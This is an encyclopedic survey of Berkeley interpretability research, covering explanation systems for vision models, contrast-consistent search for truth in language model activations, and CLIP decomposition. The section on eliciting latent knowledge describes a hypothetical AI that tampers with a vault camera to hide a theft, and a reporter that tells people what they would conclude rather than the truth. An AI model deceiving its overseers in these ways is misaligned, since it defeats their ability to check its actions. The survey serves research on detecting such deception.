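# UC Berkeley interpretability research, from probing for latent knowledge to automated description of models

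## The research groups, the models and the basic terms

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. It is needed because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. Engineers choose that procedure and the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

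Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked on this problem since 2016. Most of their systems produce results in words, or as a yes or no answer to a question written in words. A result might be that one collection of messages concerns the military more often than another, or that one component of an image model responds mainly to shapes.

### People and institutions

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, leads the group behind most of the work since 2022. He has worked with four Berkeley colleagues: Dan Klein in language processing, Alexei Efros and Trevor Darrell in computer vision, and Joseph Gonzalez in computer systems. Students led most of the papers.

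Darrell's work is the earliest. He, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built a network that names the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence justifying its answer (*Generating Visual Explanations*, 2016). The last paper from this early period is *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018). Klein and Steinhardt both worked on *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which uses a language model to state how two collections of text differ. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) continued this work. Klein and Steinhardt also worked on *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find truth values inside a language model without labelled examples.

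Three projects followed in 2023. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) automated the search for systematic errors in models that handle both images and text, in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied the image model CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Lisa Dunlap worked with Darrell, Gonzalez and Steinhardt to extend the comparison of text collections to images. The resulting paper, *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes in words how two sets of images differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the writing habits of two language models differ.

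Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen worked with Steinhardt on LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's internal state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds directly on LatentQA with more varied training data, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which is about explanations that others can verify, cites it.

Some of the researchers behind this work were not at Berkeley. Haotian Ye, who shares first authorship of the CCS paper with Collin Burns, was at Peking University. The paper on image sets has eight authors, three of whom were at Stanford, including Yuhui Zhang, who shares first authorship with Dunlap, and Serena Yeung-Levy, one of four researchers who shared the advising. Zeynep Akata and Bernt Schiele, of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, co-wrote the bird paper. Most of the models studied came from companies such as OpenAI, which made both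 CLIP and GPT-3.

Part of the work has since moved outside the university. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that launched in October 2024, according to a profile of Steinhardt published by SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Steinhardt is its chief executive. Schwettmann is its chief scientist and a research scientist at MIT, where she took her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences, according to her page at MATS, a training programme in AI safety. In its founding letter, Transluce argues for tools that are open and that scale with computing power. It released three such tools with the letter: a pipeline that writes descriptions of neurons, an interface for inspecting and steering what the neurons represent, and an agent that searches for inputs that bring out a given behaviour.

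### Activations, neurons, attention heads and probes

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the question "Are cats mammals?", one of the sample questions in the CCS paper, with the answer "Yes" attached. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them.

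An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. The token "cats" has one activation after each layer. Activations change with the input text, unlike weights, which are fixed after training. Researchers who want a single vector for the whole statement often use the activation of the last token, here "Yes", because in many language models only the last position can draw on the whole statement.

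The models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. One part contains *attention heads*, parallel units that move information between positions. To update the activation at "Yes", a head gives each position it can draw on a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the activation at each position by a fixed matrix and by that position's weight, then adds up the results. If nearly all the weight falls on "cats", the head has in effect carried information about cats to the end of the sentence.

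The other part works on each position separately, and its units are *neurons*. A neuron produces one number per position. In the easy case, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with the colour blue, that number is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere. Changing it by hand pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons, however, are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron that is strongly active on "cats" might be just as active on tax law. A one-line description of such a neuron will be incomplete or vague.

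Polysemantic neurons are the main reason for the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature *i* in the dictionary is a direction *dᵢ* in activation space. For an activation *a*, the autoencoder computes strengths *fᵢ*, nearly all of them zero, such that

*a* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + … + *fₙdₙ*.

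The activation at "cats" might consist of a large amount of one feature, a small amount of another and none of ten thousand others. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. But the training yields only directions and strengths, so a person or an automated system still has to examine the texts on which a feature is active and name it. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

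A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations while the model itself stays fixed. The usual version takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and squeezes it into a probability:

*p* = σ(θ · *a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe learns only the vector θ and the number *b*. For a made-up activation of three numbers, *a* = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with θ = (1, 1, 2) and *b* = 0, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If the researcher trained the probe to recognise true statements, this output is an 88% probability that "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true. Geometrically, θ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it.

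High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information and that a simple function can extract it. To find out whether the model also uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction θ from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Latent knowledge* is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output states it. Burns and colleagues look for this knowledge in the activations rather than asking the model, because training can lead a model to give false answers. A model that learns by imitating human text may repeat human misconceptions, and a model rewarded when human raters like its answers may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In both cases, the activations can still carry the correct information.

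The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation separate from the university, gave the problem its best-known form in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault guarding a diamond. At its core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage. Some of those actions may be far too complicated for a person to follow, and one may let the diamond be taken while tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal.

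The footage looks normal. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly, because the tampering is why it looks normal. ARC asks how to train a model to report the tampering.

The obvious approach is to attach a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues object that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so they have the same training error. They differ only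 when the footage is misleading, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe even if it is gone. Mistakes by the human labellers make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so matches the labels better than the translator does.

The argument assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are much messier, but reply that a method has to work in simple cases that could occur. They expect messiness, if anything, to make honest reporting harder. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

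The argument also applies to a probe trained on human labels, which is a small reporter and could likewise end up tracking what people would say. CCS uses no labels, partly for this reason. However, its first tests used ordinary yes-or-no tasks whose answers people already knew. Good average accuracy on such tasks is evidence that a method can work, but it falls well short of what ARC wanted, which was a training strategy for which nobody could construct a counterexample.

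### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that both produce vectors in one shared space. Given a photograph of a cat, the image encoder in the version that Gandelsman and colleagues studied cuts the picture into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Every patch has an activation at every layer, and attention heads move information between patches. An additional position with no patch of its own, the class token, gathers information from the rest, and a final matrix turns its activation into the vector *v* that stands for the whole image. The text encoder turns a sentence into a vector *w* of the same length. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

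sim = (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP trains on batches of images with their captions. Training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training. One encodes "An image of a cat", "An image of a dog" and so on, and picks the sentence most similar to the photograph.

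Because CLIP represents images and sentences in the same space, researchers can use sentences to label parts of its image encoder. The vector for an image is a sum of contributions from these parts, and each contribution lies in the shared space, so a researcher can look for the sentences closest to what a single attention head adds. The quality of the labels is limited by how well CLIP represents language. Tong and colleagues found that its text encoder tends to ignore quantifiers, so it gives nearly the same vector to descriptions of a shelf with a few books and a shelf with many.

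### Internals, behaviour and data

Some Berkeley systems describe a model's internals, such as its activations, neurons or attention heads. Others describe data, and when the data are a model's outputs or mistakes, the result is a description of the model's behaviour. To describe internals, a researcher needs the weights, or at least the activations, and companies rarely release either for their strongest models. Outputs are enough to describe behaviour, so Dunlap and colleagues could compare GPT-4, whose weights are private, with the openly available Llama 3.

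The two kinds of claim also need different tests. Researchers can test the claim that one set of texts is more formal than another by counting how often it holds on texts that weren't used to produce it. A claim about an attention head needs more testing, because a description may fit everything the head responds to without explaining how the head affects the final output.

Some methods can serve both purposes. Zhong and colleagues designed their system for collections of text, but they point out that one collection can be inputs that activate a neuron and the other inputs that do not. The sentence that separates the two then describes the neuron. Hendricks and colleagues, by contrast, meant their 2016 bird explanations as justifications, sentences about visible features that fit the predicted species, and distinguished them from accounts of how the network reached its decision. These explanations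 are still easy to mistake for descriptions of internals.

In order of date, the main works and events are:

| Date | Work or event | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Hendricks and colleagues | Data: visible evidence for a predicted class |
| July 2018 | *Grounding Visual Explanations* | Data: visible evidence for a predicted class |
| December 2021 | ARC's report on latent knowledge | States the problem |
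| January 2022 | Zhong and colleagues | Data: differences between text collections |
| December 2022 | Burns and colleagues (CCS) | Internals: truth values in activations |
| February 2023 | *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* | Data: differences between text collections |
| June 2023 | Tong and colleagues | Behaviour: systematic failures |
| October 2023 | Gandelsman and colleagues | Internals: CLIP's attention heads and image regions |
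| December 2023 | Dunlap and colleagues (image sets) | Data and behaviour: differences between image sets |
| October 2024 | Dunlap and colleagues (VibeCheck) | Behaviour: differences between language models |
| October 2024 | Launch of Transluce | Internals and behaviour |
| December 2024 | LatentQA, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 | Internals: answers to questions about activations |
| December 2025 | *Activation Oracles* | Internals: the same task with broader training |

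## Berkeley's early vision systems that explained their decisions in words, 2016–2018

Between 2016 and 2018, Trevor Darrell's group published four papers on systems that accompany a vision network's output with a sentence meant to explain it. Two papers cover identifying bird species, one covers answering questions about photographs, and one covers driving. In each system, a separate component writes the sentence after training on sentences written by people. The sentence may therefore give reasons that fit the network's output but are not the reasons behind it.

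Hendricks and colleagues call an explanation *introspective* if it describes how the model arrived at its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". Their own system aims to give a *justification* instead, such as "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". Some later papers call this a *rationalization*. A justification can accurately describe the photograph without mentioning anything that influenced the classifier.

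The papers differ on how much it matters whether an explanation shows what caused a system's decision. Hendricks and colleagues preferred justifications because people who know nothing about computer vision can use them. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) accept that a justification may not help an engineer debug a system, but they consider producing one a basic problem for AI in its own right. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) favour introspective explanations, which represent a causal relationship between a system's input and its behaviour and so could help people anticipate what a vehicle will do. They consider rationalizations less useful for that purpose.

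### A bird classifier that justifies its answer

The 2016 system uses an existing classifier that identifies the correct species in 84% of the photographs in its dataset. Hendricks and colleagues take the activation at the classifier's next-to-last layer, a vector of 8,192 numbers, and pass it to a sentence generator together with the predicted species. The generator is a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and produces one word at a time. Later Berkeley work also trains a decoder to turn a model's activations into language, but for a different purpose.

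The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which holds 11,788 images of 200 species. Other researchers had already collected five sentences for each image. The people who wrote them described the bird without arguing that it belonged to a particular species, so a typical sentence might mention a white bird with grey wings, which fits several species. A generator that only imitated these sentences would often leave out the features that distinguish a species, so Hendricks and colleagues trained their generator with two losses.

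The *relevance loss* rewards the generator for predicting each next word of the human sentence, given the words so far, the image *I* and the species *C*:

*L_R* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wₜ₊₁* | *w₀*, …, *wₜ*, *I*, *C*).

The sum runs over all words of the *N* sentences in a training batch. (Hendricks and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although they minimise the result.)

The *discriminative loss* applies to whole sentences. The generator first samples a sentence *s* of its own. A second network, which receives the sentence but not the photograph, then estimates which species it describes. The reward is the probability that this network gives to the correct species, *R*(*s*) = *p*(*C* | *s*). Training minimises

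*L_R* − λ E[*R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over sampled sentences and λ sets the weight of the reward. Scoring the whole sentence matters because "black" and "red eye" may each fit many birds, while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird.

Choosing a word is a discrete step, so the reward has no derivative for ordinary training to use. Hendricks and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that replaces the missing derivative with *R*(*s*) ∇ log *p*(*s*). In effect, each update makes a sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward. A sentence with a reward of 0.9 has its gradient weighted eighteen times as heavily as one with a reward of 0.05.

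For comparison, they trained a *description* model that receives only the photograph and a *definition* model that receives only the species, so it produces the same sentence for every picture of that species. Their main automatic measure was CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a sentence shares with human sentences and gives rare sequences more weight. The full system scored 56.7, the definition model 43.8 and the description model 42.0. Without the discriminative loss, the full system fell to 44.7, so that loss accounts for most of its lead over the other two models.

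They also compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and ranked the species by similarity. The correct species ranked 13th on average for the full system, 16th for the definition model and 24th for the description model.

The human evaluation was small, and its result was less clear. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 images. The full system had the best mean rank, 2.78, but random ranking would average 3. Hendricks and colleagues call the description model the runner-up in their text, but their table lists the definition model second, at 2.92, and the description model fourth, at 3.11.

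The definition model also shows a weakness in the automatic scores. It never received the photograph, yet its sentences matched people's descriptions of that photograph slightly better than the description model's did. A model can therefore score well by describing what a species usually looks like. In another test, Hendricks and colleagues paired photographs of a Baltimore oriole and a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a colourful species. The resulting sentences mentioned colours that were not in the pictures.

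The generator receives the classifier's activation, but neither loss depends on which features led the classifier to its answer, so training doesn't require the sentences to report what the classifier relied on. If a sentence mentions a red eye, a researcher would have to alter the eye in the photograph and check whether the predicted species changes to find out whether the classifier used it. Hendricks and colleagues report no such test.

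### Checking that the named parts are in the image

A sentence fails even as a justification if it mentions a typical feature of the species whether or not that feature is visible in the image. *Grounding Visual Explanations* addresses this by sampling 100 sentences from the 2016 generator and choosing among them. Software splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak", and an existing model finds the image region that best matches each phrase and scores the match. A new network, the *phrase-critic*, uses the phrases, regions and matching scores to score the whole sentence. The system discards sentences that are not fluent and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains.

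To train the critic, Hendricks and her co-authors made slightly wrong sentences by changing attributes in correct human-written ones, for example "red head" to "black head". They trained it to score each correct sentence at least one point above its altered version. Sentences from other images had worked less well because many were either too obviously wrong or accidentally right.

Three annotators then checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test images. According to the paper's table, every phrase was correct in 61.97% of the critic's sentences, compared with 52.10% of the 2016 system's. The paper's text gives these figures as 59.67% and 51.49%. The critic improved accuracy by either set of figures, but about four in ten of its sentences still contained an error. For example, it accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

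The critic can also be used to explain why a bird does not belong to another species. It takes features typical of the other species, finds the one that matches the photograph worst, and negates it. For example, a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill. The paper calls these explanations counterfactual, but they contrast two species and don't establish that the classifier would have changed its answer if the bird had a long flat bill.

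The critic compares the words with the image after the classifier has made its prediction, so none of this makes the sentence reflect the classifier's own process more closely. The paper acknowledges this and describes its aim as rationalization.

### Human justifications and a pointing map

Both bird systems learned from descriptions, whereas Park and colleagues collected justifications and built two datasets from them. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs about photographs. The researchers left out questions such as "What color is the banana?", whose answers are hard to explain, and favoured questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for photographs of 397 activities. Its annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..".

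The Pointing and Justification model first answers a question about an image. A second part then combines the image, the question and the answer into an *attention map*, a 14 × 14 grid of weights over the image. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each region contributes to the sentence generator. The grid is also the visual half of the explanation. When the model answers "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?", it points at a hot dog and mentions its toppings. The model learned to produce the map while learning to produce the sentences, without any training on marked regions.

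Human judges compared the model's sentences with human-written ones, using only questions the model had answered correctly. On VQA-X, they rated 45.1% of the model's sentences as equal to or better than the human ones. When Park and colleagues trained the same model on descriptions instead of justifications, the figure was 34.5%. On ACT-X, the figures were 38.2% with justifications and 22.9% with descriptions, and the 2016 bird system, retrained on descriptions of the ACT-X photographs, reached 17.4%. Justifications were therefore much better training data than descriptions.

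Park and colleagues changed their minds about whether their model is introspective. In *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that it is, because the part that answers has its own attention map, which people can inspect. But for a photograph of a skier in the same version, the answering map covers the skis and legs, while the explanation map covers other evidence that the written explanation mentions. They observed there that the model need not use the same evidence to decide and to justify. In the published version (2018), they call their model a third-person, post-hoc rationalization, like one person's account of why another person acted.

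The published figures support the later wording. Park and colleagues asked people to mark the regions that justify each answer and measured how well each map agreed with the marks. The correlation was 0.34 for the explanation map and 0.22 for the answering map on VQA-X, and 0.39 and 0.01 on ACT-X. The explanation map had learned to highlight the regions people would mark, which for activities were almost unrelated to where the answering part placed its attention. An explanation map that faithfully copied the answering map would have had the same low correlations.

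Such explanations can still be useful. In another experiment, people saw the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model was right, which it was half the time. On ACT-X, their guesses were 80.5% accurate with the explanation and 51.5% without it. For example, if the explanation for a photograph of someone painting a room mentions pushing a vacuum cleaner, people can tell that the model was wrong. The explanation reveals which answer the model gave, but not how the model arrived at it.

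*Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) criticised Park and colleagues' approach on these grounds within months. It proposed training only on human explanations that agree with the answering model's actual reasoning, and aligning two further maps, computed from gradients, that show which image regions matter to the answer and which matter to the explanation.

### Tying the explanation to a driving controller

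Kim and colleagues had meanwhile built a similar link for driving. Their controller uses dashboard-camera video and measurements such as speed to predict acceleration and change of course. It divides the image into 240 regions, gives each region an attention weight, and computes a weighted sum of the regions' vectors. A region with zero weight at that moment cannot affect the output through this sum. The researchers trained the controller first and then froze it, so that learning to explain could not change how it drove.

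They compared three ways of connecting the sentence generator, which in every version also received the predicted acceleration and course:

- With *strong alignment*, the generator uses the controller's own weighted sums.
- With *weak alignment*, the generator has its own attention map and pays a penalty when the map differs from the controller's.
- In the *rationalization* version, the generator has its own map and no penalty.

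If *cᵢ* is the controller's weight on region *i* and *eᵢ* the generator's, the penalty at each moment is proportional to

Σ *cᵢ* (log *cᵢ* − log *eᵢ*),

a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the maps are identical and grows large when the generator ignores a region on which the controller puts much weight.

The training sentences came from a new dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), which has more than 77 hours of driving in 6,984 videos. Annotators imagined being driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why, for example that the car moves left "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

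Kim and colleagues had human judges rate explanations for 250 stretches of video. The judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the explanations with strong alignment. The highest and lowest results differ by only nine explanations, so the three versions did about equally well with the judges. On CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, both aligned versions scored higher than the rationalizations, with 69.5 for weak alignment and 66.1 for strong alignment, compared with 62.0.

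Of the four systems, this one can most plausibly be called introspective. In one example, the controller's attention covered a vehicle ahead, and the aligned versions generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalization version's explanation missed that vehicle and attributed the behaviour to a right turn.

However, alignment constrains which parts of the image the generator uses, but not the words it produces. Two networks can use the same region for different reasons. The controller might respond to a bright patch that the generator has learned to label a traffic light. People who watched others drive wrote the explanations used for training, so these describe the driver's reasons only secondhand and the controller's not at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can currently collect true explanations of the controller to use as training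 data.

They also concede that a region can receive attention without affecting the output. Earlier work by Kim and the Berkeley computer scientist John Canny had tested attended regions and filtered out those with no effect, which removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. The 2018 system leaves out that filter, so its explanations are only partly introspective, since they are tied to regions that might have influenced the controller.

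The ratings could not show how faithfully the explanations reflected the controller, because both the judges and CIDEr-D reward explanations that sound right to people. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have done worse with the judges because the controller also attends to places where a stop sign, for example, could be but is not. If so, the explanations were less convincing because they followed the controller's attention more closely.

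### Datasets still in use

BDD-X is still used in driving research. *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses the language of its explanations and describes the dataset as a benchmark for explainable automated vehicles. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) both run experiments on it. The collision paper recommends BDD-X for measuring the quality of causal explanations. However, the annotations cannot show how well a model explains its own decision, because a high score means agreement with an onlooker's account of a human driver.

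*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) uses VQA-X to test systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Its attacks vary the text and manipulate the images to expose inconsistent explanations.

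## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth in a model's activations without labels

The vision systems of 2016–2018 learned to explain by training on sentences people had written, so their explanations tended towards what people would say. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no human answers in training. Burns and colleagues released the method in December 2022 and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It takes a set of yes-or-no questions and a model's activations, and produces a probe that answers the questions without using the model's own answers.

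CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to a clear question. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a language model to be consistent in this way. If that is correct, a direction in activation space that gives a statement and its negation opposite values has a good chance of being related to truth.

### Building and centring the contrast pairs

The first step turns each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of these is true, and the method does not need a label showing which. Other pairs of opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. For tasks with more than two possible answers, such as sorting news articles into four topics, Burns and colleagues offered the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, in random order. Setting this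 up requires the correct label, but CCS never receives it.

The researchers run both statements through the model and record the activation of the last token at one layer, *a*⁺ for "Yes" and *a*⁻ for "No". The two activations differ partly because one statement is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give the two members of every pair opposite values, so this difference has to go. CCS removes it by subtracting each group's mean:

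*c*⁺ = *a*⁺ − μ⁺ and *c*⁻ = *a*⁻ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of all the statements that end in "Yes" and μ⁻ the average of those that end in "No". Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but consider that less important.

A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose one number in the activation is 5 after "Yes" and 0 after "No", plus 1 if the statement is true or minus 1 if it is false. If "Yes" is right for half the questions, the "Yes" statements have values of 6 and 4, with a mean of 5, and the "No" statements have values of 1 and −1, with a mean of 0. Subtracting each group's mean leaves 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. But if "Yes" were right for all the questions, every "Yes" statement would have the value 6 and every "No" statement −1, so subtracting the means would leave 0 everywhere and erase the difference between true and false.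 The step therefore needs a set of questions reasonably balanced between "Yes" and "No" answers.

### The two losses

The probe has the usual form, and the same θ and *b* apply to both members of a pair:

*p*⁺ = σ(θ · *c*⁺ + *b*) and *p*⁻ = σ(θ · *c*⁻ + *b*).

Here *p*⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" statement is true and *p*⁻ the probability that the "No" statement is true. CCS adjusts θ and *b* to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs. The *consistency loss* is small when the two probabilities add up to 1:

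*L*_consistency = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))².

The *confidence loss* is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

*L*_confidence = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

After training, both *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". They need not be exactly equal, so CCS averages them:

*p*(Yes) = ½ (*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻).

The prediction is "Yes" if this average is above 0.5. The following values show what each loss contributes:

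| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, both losses are low, and the answer is "Yes" with a probability of ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The confidence loss rules out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. The consistency loss rules out a probe that calls every statement false, which would satisfy the confidence loss.

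Burns and colleagues train the probe from a random direction for 1,000 passes over the data. They repeat this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest total loss, which also requires no labels.

CCS can sort statements into two groups, but it cannot determine which group is true. As the last two rows of the table show, a probe that gives every true statement 1 and every false statement 0 has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that does the reverse. Changing the sign of θ and *b* turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*, which leaves both losses unchanged when the probabilities in each pair add up to 1.

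Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the probe both ways on each test set and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels, though only to choose between two options. It also means CCS can never score below 50%, and a probe that was wrong 70% of the time would be reported as 70% accurate. They compared CCS to the model's own answers, which they did not score this way.

Burns and colleagues did describe a way to choose the sign without labels, but they didn't test it. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Where the probe puts these compound statements then shows which group is true and which is false. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Taking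 the better of the two accuracies is still common, though, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does so in its comparison with CCS.

### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of a text, choosing the more plausible ending of a story, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), used 60% for training and 40% for testing, and worded each task in about nine different ways.

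They compared CCS with two other methods. In *calibrated zero-shot* prompting, the model answers without seeing any solved examples. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers, and shift the threshold so that each answer comes out about equally often. The other method was an ordinary supervised probe trained on the correct labels, which served as an upper limit. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

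| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| *Mean of these five* | *67.2* | *71.2* | *83.7* |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The paper's abstract mentions six models and an average gain of 4%, but the average leaves out T0. The exclusion is reasonable because T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Including T0 would shrink CCS's lead over zero-shot prompting from 4 points to 1.2.

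The gain also comes mostly from T5. On the other four models, CCS beat the models' own answers by an average of just under 2 points, and on RoBERTa it did worse. Burns and colleagues calculate a standard error of at most 0.8 points for their averages, but that covers only the choice of test examples. Using different models or tasks could change the result by more.

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe. Some of the remaining gap may exist because a supervised probe can also learn how the people who labelled a dataset understood the task, not because CCS missed truth that the probe found.

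Still, CCS usually matched or beat the models' own answers without training on any correct answers. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the question. The standard deviation across prompts averaged 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

### When the model's answers are wrong

CCS would be of little use against false answers if it only recovered what the models would have answered anyway. To test whether it did, Burns and colleagues put a list of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as that Abraham Lincoln was the US president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped this would lead the models to answer wrongly, since language models tend to continue a text the way it began.

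The prefix lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the paper's most direct evidence that activations can carry a correct answer when the output does not. The prefix had little effect on the other five models, whose zero-shot accuracy changed by no more than 3.2 points and went up for RoBERTa and GPT-J.

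It is also unclear why UnifiedQA did worse. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the model may simply have handled an unusual input badly. Burns and colleagues support the imitation explanation by pointing out that several of the absurd answers were numbers, and that numbers then appeared among the model's most likely next words.

UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The prefix had little effect on CCS's accuracy when CCS used encoder activations, but with decoder activations the accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers did.

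Other results, which don't depend on the prefix, also suggest that CCS does more than recover the model's output. For both T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better on the middle layers than on the last ones, where we would expect it to do best if it were only recovering the output. Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They gave it product reviews with no words missing and put the answer in the middle of the text, so the output at the last token had little to do with the question. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the output.

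### What the probe might be detecting

High accuracy on one dataset could come from a quirk of that dataset, so Burns and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on all the others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same task. A direction that separates good reviews from bad ones also helped to separate right from wrong answers on quite different tasks. However, the researchers computed new group means for each dataset, so a probe still needs unlabelled examples from any new task it is used on.

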